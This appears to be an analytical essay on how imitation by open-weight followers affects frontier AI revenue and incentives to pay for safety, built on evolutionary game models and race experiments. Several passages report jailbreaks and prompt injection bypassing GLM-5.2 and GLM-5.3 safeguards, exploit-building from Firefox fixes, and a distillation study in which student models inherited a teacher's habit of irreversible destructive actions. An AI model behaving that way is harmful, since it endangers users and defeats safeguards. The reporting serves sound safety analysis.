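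For AI, the shared resource is the money customers will pay for a leading model. Frontier developers add to it by making models worth paying for, and followers reduce it by cutting prices. Unlike in the pasture example, low revenue makes innovating less attractive, so fewer firms innovate, followers compete harder on price, and revenue falls further.

The copying game can include this. Suppose that b, instead of staying at 10, moves gradually towards 2.5 + 10x. At 75% innovators it is still 10, so the base-case mix looks exactly as it did before. But once b has adjusted, the payoff gap is

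−8(x − 0.25)(x − 0.75)

Innovating pays better than imitating only when between 25% and 75% of firms innovate. Below 25%, innovators die out because revenue has fallen so far that even a lone innovator would lose 1.5. If b were fixed, the industry would return to 75% from any start that included some innovators. If b adjusts slowly, a short dip below 25% would do little harm, but a long price war could eliminate innovators.

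A cycle could occur only if low prices hurt followers more than frontier developers. DeepSeek's price rise suggests that followers cannot keep cutting prices forever, and a frontier developer that made a large advance just as followers ran out of money could charge a lot for it. Cloutier and colleagues describe a similar pattern of eras in which one lab jumps ahead and the rest catch up, but their eras concern the gap in capability, not the share of firms of each kind.

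Followers seem to be pushing prices down. Carey reports that Mozilla attributes the fall in the price of GPT-4-class models largely to open-weight releases. That claim deserves some caution because Mozilla campaigns for open models and its chief technology officer has called Mozilla's report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that, on a gateway run by the software company Vercel, open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August and the average price per token fell by 23.2%.

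A price cut can raise revenue and still eliminate profit. *2026 Ai開源模型逼近巨頭 獲利鴻溝卻難跨越* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese article, reports that price pressure from open models forced OpenAI to cut the price of Luna, its entry-level model, by 80%, and that usage then rose about tenfold. Ten times the usage at a fifth of the price is twice the revenue. But if a request had sold for 10 cents and cost 4 to serve, it would now sell for 2, and OpenAI would have to halve its serving cost to break even, with nothing left for training.

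So far, the effect on frontier revenue looks small. In August, the lead economist at Ramp, which tracks companies' spending, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). New buyers were still choosing the established American labs. The price difference is also small in some comparisons. Tunguz (2026) calculates that the median leading open-weight model costs only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest costs about 90% less.

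Usage data give a rough upper limit on the revenue closed models lose to open ones. Between May and September 2025, open models handled about a fifth of requests on OpenRouter but earned only 4% of the revenue, because closed models cost nearly six times as much per request, according to Business Standard (2026). If all those requests would otherwise have gone to closed models at their usual price, closed models lost a fifth of their potential revenue. Most customers would probably have bought less at six times the price, so the true loss was smaller. OpenRouter accounts for only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, according to MIT Sloan. By June 2026, open models' share of its tokens had risen to 65%, so the same reasoning no longer rules out a very large loss.

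Frontier developers could keep most of the revenue while handling only a small share of requests. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one investor says open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, and Mozilla's chief technology officer says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. If each of the remaining 5% of requests cost 50 times as much as each of the others, that 5% would bring in about 72% of the revenue.

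### Reacting to old payoffs

The replicator equation assumes that firms respond to payoffs as they are now. A company that decides to train at the frontier is usually responding to last year's revenue, and its new data centre opens later still. If firms react to payoffs that are τ time units old, the base case becomes

x′(t) = x(t)(1 − x(t))(6 − 8x(t − τ))

Let y be the distance from the stable mix, x − 0.75. Close to that mix, x(1 − x) is about 0.75 × 0.25, and multiplying this by 8 gives

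y′(t) = −1.5y(t − τ)

Without a delay, the distance from the stable mix shrinks smoothly, halving every 0.46 time units. With a delay τ, firms overshoot the stable mix because they are responding to payoffs from before they passed it. If τ is below about 1.05 (1.5τ < π/2), each overshoot is smaller than the last and the industry settles. Above that limit, the overshoots grow until the industry keeps swinging between too many innovators and too few.

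The time units are arbitrary, so the limit on the delay is best expressed as a ratio. The mix stays stable if the delay is no more than about 2.3 times as long as the industry would take, without any delay, to halve its distance from that mix. If halving takes a year, the limit is about 2.3 years. Just above the limit, a full swing takes about four times the delay, or about nine years. ChatGPT came out four years ago, so nobody could have seen a full swing yet.

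This delay is the time a company takes to change its strategy when payoffs change. It differs from the capability lag, which is the time a follower's model takes to catch up. A follower could match every new model within three months and still need two years to become a frontier developer. A shorter lag moves the stable mix towards imitators, whereas a longer delay makes the mix less stable without moving it.

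If a shorter lag raises θ from 0.8 to 0.9, the industry reacts more strongly to any departure from the stable mix, and the longest safe delay falls from 1.05 to 0.79.

The equation also exaggerates the danger by giving every firm the same delay. If firms instead respond to an average of past payoffs, with weights that fall exponentially with age, the base-case mix is stable however far back the average reaches. Overshoots can still happen, but they always shrink. AI developers differ in how quickly they can raise money and build data centres, which should help stabilise the mix, but they also read the same news and may all invest at the same time.

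### A handful of unequal firms

Falniowski and Pliś model firms as a continuum, in which each firm is too small to affect the others. When there are only a few firms, one firm's decision changes the payoffs for all of them.

Suppose that only three firms play the base-case copying game, and two innovate. The innovators earn 6 each, while the imitator earns 8 because it can copy both. In a large population, other firms would switch to imitating until this advantage disappeared. With three firms, an innovator that switched after seeing the imitator earn 8 would have only one innovator left to copy, and its payoff would fall from 6 to 4. The innovators therefore have no reason to switch, and the imitator keeps its advantage.

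A forward-looking firm would work this out before switching. It might also commit to following to try to get the better role, but if all three firms did so, none would innovate. Population games cannot represent this kind of strategy because their players consider only current payoffs.

One large firm can also change the parameters. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the redactions work, they lower the copying fraction. Similarly, OpenAI's 80% price cut changed what every rival could charge.

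The firms are also very unequal. If Anthropic stopped training frontier models, the number of innovators would fall by one, but followers would lose one of their main sources of new advances. A small follower's exit would change the share of innovators by a similar amount but barely affect the other firms.

Firms can also leave the frontier more easily than they can join it. A frontier developer can cut its research budget and become a follower within months, but a follower needs chips, staff and billions of dollars to become a frontier developer. The share of frontier developers can therefore fall faster than it rises.

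### Followers with other sources of money

A company can still make money from a model it gives away. Moonshot can charge for subscriptions and for access through its own servers, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. But when customers download the weights or use another company's servers, the developer may earn nothing from them. The American legal technology firm Harvey, for instance, built its model Tenet on Moonshot's Kimi K3.

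Some followers can afford to give models away because they sell something else. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* connects Baidu's open releases to its other products, which include AI chips and PaddlePaddle, a framework for building AI software. Free models can attract developers who then use the chips and the framework. Governments have other motives for releasing models. Switzerland's public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

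In the copying game, outside money of this kind works like an extra payment s to every imitator. The stable share of innovators becomes

x* = (b − c − s) / (θb)

If each imitator receives support of s = 2, a fifth of an innovator's revenue in the base case, the share of innovators falls from 75% to 50%. If s is 6 or more, nobody innovates. Supporting innovators instead has the opposite effect. A payment of 2 to each innovator halves the cost of innovating and is just enough to eliminate imitators. Meta's advertising profits have supported both strategies at different times.

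Some firms may not respond to payoffs at all. A government that wants a national model for reasons of security or language may keep funding one however little it earns. If 40% of firms are followers of this kind, the remaining firms all innovate, but the share of innovators cannot exceed 60%, which is below the 75% that the formula gives.

### A sequence of games

Falniowski and Pliś suggest treating growth as a sequence of games, which allows the parameters to change from game to game. But a new frontier model appears every 51 days and data centres take years to plan, so a new game begins long before firms have finished responding to the last one, and the industry doesn't have time to settle.

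The outcome depends on whether payoffs fluctuate or follow a trend. Suppose the cost of innovating alternates between 4 and 7 while b stays at 10. The stable share of innovators alternates between 75% and 37.5%, but firms that switch slowly respond to the average payoffs, so the actual share stays near 56%. If the share can fall three times as fast as it rises, it stays near 47%. In that case, volatile payoffs reduce the number of innovators even though the average cost is the same.

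If the parameters follow a trend, the industry lags behind it. Under the replicator equation, a population near a slowly moving stable mix is roughly where that mix was some time ago. The lag is about the time the population would take to close 63% of its distance from a fixed target. If that takes two years, the industry's current mix would suit the costs and prices of two years ago, and today's number of frontier developers would be weak evidence of whether today's payoffs can support them.

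The formula for x* is therefore a poor guide to how many frontier developers there will be. The tests of whether each strategy is profitable when rare are more reliable, because they can use current costs and prices and do not assume that the industry has settled. They still need the actual profits of a few particular companies, including any money from governments or other products. They also omit the risk of catastrophe, which models of AI races include.

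## How copying affects the incentive to pay for safety

Frontier developers pay for safety work as well as research, and followers can avoid part of that cost. How much depends on the kind of work, because some of it helps every developer and some has an effect only on the servers of the company that pays for it.

### Who benefits from safety work

A safety spillover is a benefit that safety work provides to developers who did not pay for it. Published methods and evaluations help the most people. For example, ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is a public test of how well an AI model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Any company or government can run it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses it to examine a Chinese open-weight model.

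Training a model to refuse dangerous requests or to check before deleting a file has a narrower effect. It protects the model's users and the people the model could harm, but it doesn't change other models unless their developers distil from this one. If the weights are public, anyone can remove the refusals by training the model further or editing the weights directly.

Some safety measures work only while the developer controls the weights. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes several at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic let only invited organisations, eventually about 200, use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Fable 5, a related public model, passes high-risk security questions to a safer model. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Such an order would not have disabled downloaded copies of an open-weight model.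 eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation running its own copy has to handle access controls, logging and monitoring itself.

| Safety work | Who benefits | Can a follower add it to its own model for free? | Does it survive the release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods and evaluations | Every developer and its users | Yes, apart from the cost of applying it | Yes |
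| Training one model | That model's users and people it could harm | Partly, through distillation | Until someone removes it |
| Monitoring, access limits, withdrawal | Anyone whom misuse could harm | No | No |

### A safety cost in the copying game

Suppose that each innovator in the copying game also pays s for safety. (In the discussion of outside funding, s was money that imitators received, but here it is a cost.) In the base case, where b = 10, c = 4, θ = 0.8 and e = 0, an innovator then earns 6 − s and an imitator earns 8x. The share of innovators settles at

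x* = (6 − s) / 8

If imitators also pay s, they earn 8x − s. Since both groups pay the same amount, the difference between their earnings doesn't change, and the share of innovators stays at 75%.

| Safety cost s | Innovators, if only they pay | Innovators, if all firms pay | Earnings per firm, either way | Average safety spending per firm, if only innovators pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 6 | 0 |
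| 1 | 62.5% | 75% | 5 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 75% | 3 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 2 | 1.00 |

As in Rogers' paradox, imitation spreads until imitators earn only 6 − s, the same as innovators, so imitators as a group gain nothing by leaving the cost of safety to innovators. But any one imitator that started paying for safety would earn s less, so none has a reason to start.

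The amount of safety work does change. At s = 2, average spending per firm is 2 if everyone pays and 1 if only innovators do. Raising each innovator's safety spending increases the total only up to a point. At s = 4, each innovator spends twice as much as at s = 2, but there are half as many innovators, so the total is the same.

Erosion makes the effect stronger. At e = 0.3, the share of innovators falls from 60% to 40% when s is 1, to 20% when s is 2, and to zero when s is 3. Imitators as a group then benefit from paying too. When s is 1, every firm earns 3.2 if only innovators pay. If all firms pay, more innovators remain for the others to copy, and every firm earns 3.8.

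The mix of innovators and imitators depends only on the difference between what each spends. If innovators pay 2 and imitators pay 1, the share of innovators is 62.5%, the same as if innovators paid 1 and imitators paid nothing. Spillovers can therefore put the developer that did the research at a disadvantage. If a frontier developer publishes its safety methods and a follower can then make its own model equally safe for half the cost, both models are safe, but the frontier developer has paid more.

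### Why shared benefits and hazards cancel out

So far, the money spent on safety has bought nothing. Suppose that it reduces the chance of an accident that would turn the public against AI and cost every firm the same amount, and call the benefit to each firm G. An innovator now earns 6 − s + G and an imitator earns 8x + G. The payoff gap is

(6 − s + G) − (8x + G) = 6 − s − 8x

G cancels out, so the size of the benefit does not affect the stable mix. If a hazard costs every firm H, then H cancels out too. This holds even if G or H depends on how many firms invest in safety, as long as all firms gain or lose equally.

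The same cancellation applies among innovators. Let y be the share of them that pay for safety. Suppose that each innovator loses 5 to the shared hazard if nobody pays, nothing if everybody pays, and a proportional amount in between. With s = 1, innovators earn 5 each if all pay and 1 each if none do. But at any given y, an innovator that doesn't pay earns 1 more than one that does. The replicator equation is

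y′ = −s·y(1 − y)

The share of firms that pay for safety falls from 90% to 10% in about 4.4 time units. Doubling the hazard would not change this time, because the size of the hazard does not appear in the equation. Firms therefore gain no selective advantage from reducing the hazard.

This result assumes so many firms that none noticeably affects the hazard. With only four innovators, a firm that stops paying for safety saves 1 but raises its own expected loss by 1.25, so a firm that weighed the two would keep paying. If one firm stops anyway, its earnings fall from 5 to 4.75, but the other three earn only 3.75. If they copy the most profitable firm, they stop paying too, and all four end up earning 1. Among a handful of large AI developers, safety spending could therefore depend on whether companies consider their own effect on the hazard or how their earnings compare with their competitors'.

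### When customers pay for safety

Safety spending can survive selection if customers pay more for a safer model, because only firms that provide one earn the extra revenue. Suppose an innovator that spends s = 1 on safety earns an extra 2 from these customers. It then earns 7 after paying for safety, compared with 6 for an innovator that doesn't pay.

The effect on the mix depends on whether followers can copy what these customers value. If they can't, the share of innovators rises from 75% to 87.5%. If imitators also get 80% of the extra revenue, the share falls slightly, to about 73%. A frontier developer would rather compete on safety that followers find hard to copy, such as monitoring.

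Some customers would pay for less safety. SaferAI, a nonprofit, could not finish a hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A security company testing a client's systems could run into the same problem and switch to a model that refuses less.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how market incentives can lead companies to pay for safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add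 its own safety training before they all compete for customers.

Safety in this model depends on the amount of training data. If the provider collects n examples and an agency adds k, the result is as safe as if the agency had collected about

k + n^ρ

examples itself. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit the agency's business less well. With ρ = 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the agency's.

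Each agency adds data until another example would cost more than it saves. Suppose this happens at a total of 300. With 10,000 examples from the provider, the agency collects 200 of its own. If the provider collects 40,000, the agency needs only 100, which saves it money but makes its chatbot no safer. The provider's data makes the chatbot safer only if the provider collects more than 90,000 examples.

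The provider gets some of the saving back through a higher fee, so it has a reason to invest even though it pays for none of the accidents. It may still invest too little because the agencies keep part of the saving. Suppose it charges by subscription and has the same bargaining power as each agency. With ρ = 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the agencies are still adding their own. The agencies would all gain by paying it to collect more, but each bargains separately.

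Competition, however, pushes the agencies to spend more on safety. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from rivals, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), an agency gains 2.3 times as much from a cost saving as the industry does. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. In the same example, they still spend slightly too little for society, counting what consumers gain from cheaper and more plentiful services but not the harm that accidents do to consumers.

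An open-weight alternative strengthens the agencies' bargaining position. In Tsoy's model, this lowers the provider's fee but doesn't change how much the provider invests in safety, as long as it stays in business. An agency that switches to the open-weight model can end up with a less safe chatbot, because Tsoy assumes that this model has only baseline safety. If the closed provider had collected 160,000 examples, equivalent to 400 of the agency's own, switching would reduce the total from 400 to 300.

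Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as safety data accumulate. This exclusion matters because the fee rewards the provider only for preventing harm that its customers would otherwise bear. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives correct advice. It has little reason to pay extra for the model to refuse to help a stranger attack a hospital, because a rival that paid nothing would be just as safe from such attacks. For harm of this kind, the cancellation result still applies.

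### Safeguards in leading open-weight models

If followers leave safety to others, their models should have weaker safeguards than frontier models. The best evidence comes from two Z.AI models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, released in June and August 2026.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around refusals). But it never refused during ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese models. Attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that it reads. GLM-5.2 resisted this better than other open-weight models but worse than closed American ones.

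GLM-5.2 did worse in SaferAI's tests, refusing none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, The Next Web reports. The two results may differ because openly malicious requests are easier to recognise than technical tasks that a legitimate researcher might also set.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.AI might use on its service, but left Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters on for the safeguard tests. This is a fair comparison of what someone trying to misuse each model would face. It is less useful for judging how much effort each company put into training, because the American models' results also depend on their filters.

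GLM-5.3 is more capable, but Anthropic researchers found its safeguards easy to defeat. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, which develops GLM-5.3, but other testers also found problems. The security company Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate simulations, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

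Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model used unshipped Firefox fixes to build working attacks on six consecutive releases, for about $1,000 each. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, and neither Z.AI nor any other company hosting the model blocked it.

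This evidence is consistent with followers spending less on safety, but copying may not be the reason. Followers may simply have less money to spend. Z.AI's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI. Releasing the weights also reduces what safety spending can achieve, as much for a frontier developer as for a follower. Still, Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open suggests that open-weight developers do not always skimp on safety.

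The evidence also comes mostly from one company, Z.AI, which may be more careful than other followers. These tests do not measure whether frontier developers have cut their safety spending because of competition from followers.

### How long access limits last

A frontier developer that holds back a dangerous capability loses sales, while everyone benefits from the delay. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's invited partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to a similar model. They think this head start ended with GLM-5.3, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

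The two models differ in capability, and the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 is even larger. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But open-weight models are catching up. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

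As the lag shrinks, access limits protect the public for less time. They may also help followers, because customers who cannot buy a capability from a frontier developer may buy it from the first follower to offer it. In the copying game, this would raise the copying fraction, in addition to the effect of the safety cost. If s = 1 and θ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the share of innovators falls from 62.5% to about 56%.

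### Whether safe behaviour passes through distillation

A follower that distils a frontier model might get some of that model's safety training for free. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a student model can pick up a teacher's habits even from data that never show them.

Dang and colleagues trained a small Llama model, the teacher, on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete a file, an account or something similar. The teacher then generated 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word related to deletion and trained a fresh copy of the same Llama model, the student, on the rest.

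They then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Its first choice was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama model. In a simulated system where its actions took effect, 33.9% of its attempts ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original. The figure was 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned to take reversible actions in the same tasks, so the extra destruction came mostly from the teacher's habit rather than from distillation itself. Having another AI model check the filtered plans did not help, and it found only one in 1,200 to remove.

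The effect varied widely across three training runs with the same set-up, which produced destructive first choices 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. The effect was weaker when the teacher and student were different kinds of model, which is closer to the case of a Chinese company distilling Claude. When a Qwen model learned from the Llama teacher, the rate rose only from 16.2% to 25.5%, and one of the three runs ended below the starting rate. Students did not pick up a habit that their teachers showed only after a trigger phrase, though the teachers had learned that habit less firmly.

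Students also learned caution from a cautious teacher. When deletion was the correct response, they took a reversible action instead 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. Dang and colleagues had not filtered signs of caution out of the data, so this may be ordinary imitation. A follower wouldn't need to filter them out either, so it could cheaply inherit a frontier model's caution, including unnecessary caution.

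A follower that distills a frontier model chooses which of its answers to train on. It could discard the refusals and keep the rest, and it might also copy some of the frontier model's unnoticed faults. Neither company therefore fully controls the safety spillover from distillation. Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both models behave in ambiguous situations, since inspecting the training data is not enough.

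### What followers pay for themselves

Z.AI does some safety work itself. It reported no results for GLM-5.2's safeguards or hacking ability, but took more precautions with GLM-5.3 two months later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI warned of the model's ability to exploit security flaws and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. During the delay, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The journalists Baptista and Chen add that Z.AI screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. They quote an expert who considers Chinese risk management for open-weight models increasingly sophisticated.

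These measures cost Z.AI something, but probably not much. If an innovation loses 5% of its value a month, as in the copying game, a two-week delay costs about 2.5% of its remaining value. The newsletter *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary guardrails with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.AI could not enforce such a requirement after publishing the weights.

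Followers also publish safety work that others can use. Z.AI staff helped write the risk-management framework for open-weight models by Tse, Galeev and colleagues. The company also has a public ledger that, according to eWeek, lists 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. In the copying game, a follower like this pays part of s, which reduces the advantage of following.

### Safety benefits of open weights

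Open weights can contribute to safety. Dang and colleagues could train and compare many versions of Llama and Qwen because both are downloadable. Their experiments took about 24 hours in total on a single graphics processor, which a university group could afford. Outsiders could change a closed model's weights only if its developer gave them special access.

Open-weight models are also easier to test. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without going through Z.AI. To measure what the closed American models could do, it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get.

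Open-weight models also help defenders. Z.AI argues that advanced tools for cyber defence should be available to small security teams and open-source projects, not only to the few organisations a closed developer selects. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards, agree that its capabilities can help people secure their systems. During its Firefox experiments, Epoch AI found a previously unknown flaw and reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in late October. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more.

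The cancellation result applies to these benefits as much as to the hazards. When someone uses GLM-5.3 to find and fix a flaw in widely used software, the fix protects Anthropic's customers and Z.AI's equally, and Z.AI earns little or nothing from it. If someone instead uses the model to attack that software, Z.AI pays for the damage only if a court or a government forces it to. The market could therefore move towards or away from open-weight followers whether or not the change made the world safer.

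## What race models and experiments find about safety

A developer that skips safety work saves money in the copying game. In models of AI races it also saves time, which matters if the first developer to finish wins much more than the others. The incentive to skip safety work then depends partly on how far apart the competitors are, so the capability lag can affect safety directly as well as through revenue.

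### Races for a single prize

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, so e measures how much the teams mind losing.

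If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it by taking more risk. With e = 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.2 allows only 0.2. A close second team therefore makes the leader less safe, even though the second team never wins.

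Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With e = 1 and μ = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, the chance for two teams falls to 50%. Open-weight releases reduce this ignorance because anyone can test how capable a follower's model is.

This race ends with one winner, whereas AI developers have so far sold one model after another. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers both earn revenue in every round and compete for a large prize at the end. Unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development (s now stands for speed) and avoids the cost of precautions, but with probability p the developer suffers a setback and loses everything. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more.

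Suppose the prize is near and worth more than the revenue earned along the way. Two developers split the prize if both are safe or both are unsafe, but the unsafe pair finishes s times as fast and keeps the prize with probability 1 − p. Both therefore do better by being safe if (1 − p)s < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Against rivals who are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer earns an average of a quarter of the prize, and an unsafe one earns (1 − p)s times three quarters. Imitation therefore favours safety only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

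With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers earn more if all take the risk. Between 33% and 78%, they would earn more if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. Above 78%, they are safe without regulation. With more than two developers, the upper threshold rises.

If the prize is far away, revenue in each round matters more, and safe behavior spreads unless the risk of a setback is small. Han and colleagues also find cases in which developers are safer than they should be, but they measure welfare by developers' average earnings, which leaves out customers and bystanders.

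A company that expects to make money from one model after another is closer to the distant-prize case, while one that expects to automate AI research soon and then stay ahead permanently is closer to the near-prize case. Two developers with the same costs could therefore make different choices about safety because they disagree about the future.

### Safety as a commons

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, treat safety as something a group achieves only if enough of its members contribute. Each member starts with 1, and contributing costs c. If too few contribute, every member of the group expects to lose rm, where r is the perceived probability of harm and m is its perceived size. Contributing helps a member only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contributor short, so the advantage of contributing is

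rm × (probability of being exactly one short) − c

For example, suppose c = 0.1, rm = 0.5, and half of each group must contribute. In groups of four, contributing is worthwhile when between about 8% and 69% of the population already does it. Under the replicator equation, the share of contributors settles at about 69% if it starts above about 8%, and falls to zero if it starts below that. In groups of 20, the chance that the other members are exactly one contributor short never exceeds about 18%. The expected benefit of contributing is then at most about 0.09, which is less than the cost, so contributors always disappear.

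LaCroix and Mohseni simulate a noisier kind of imitation that includes the replicator dynamics as a special case. Depending on the settings, nobody contributes, everybody contributes (which is rare), or two outcomes are possible, a stable mix and nobody contributing. In the third case, the population may spend most of its time near either outcome. Low costs, small groups and a high perceived risk favor contributing.

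A shared hazard can affect a firm's behaviour when that firm's decision could change the outcome, as in the earlier example of four innovators. The paper models researchers in labs and departments, but the same arithmetic applies to companies. Each additional open-weight developer makes it less likely that any one company's safety work will be decisive.

### An experiment with people

Race models assume particular rules of behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simulated race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other company, and earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

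In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With the 60% cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Losers faced no such risk and kept their points.

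A player who makes the same choice in every round can expect these totals:

| Risk cap | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the 10% cap, playing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At the other two caps, matching the rival is best. At the 90% cap, playing Unsafe against a safe rival loses about 47 points compared with matching, while playing Safe against an unsafe one loses only 1.4.

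People hardly responded to these differences. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time at the 10% cap and 56% at both higher caps. At the 90% cap, a winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% version later with a different group of participants, 69% of whom were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% cap. Once the analysis accounts for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the caps is no longer statistically significant.

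A rival's last move mattered more. In one analysis, a player who had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played safe had about a 70% chance after the rival played unsafe. The planned analysis, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, found a smaller increase, to about 57%, that was not quite statistically significant. Part of the apparent response may therefore come from some pairs being more reckless than others from the start.

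The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. In the analysis most favourable to it, falling one more step behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice of the game. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and players who are ahead are slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

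### The four-strategy model

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of the same game with four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

If players reliably copy whoever earns more, Always Unsafe dominates when the risk cap is below about 20%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe between 20% and 60%, and Conditionally Safe above 60%.

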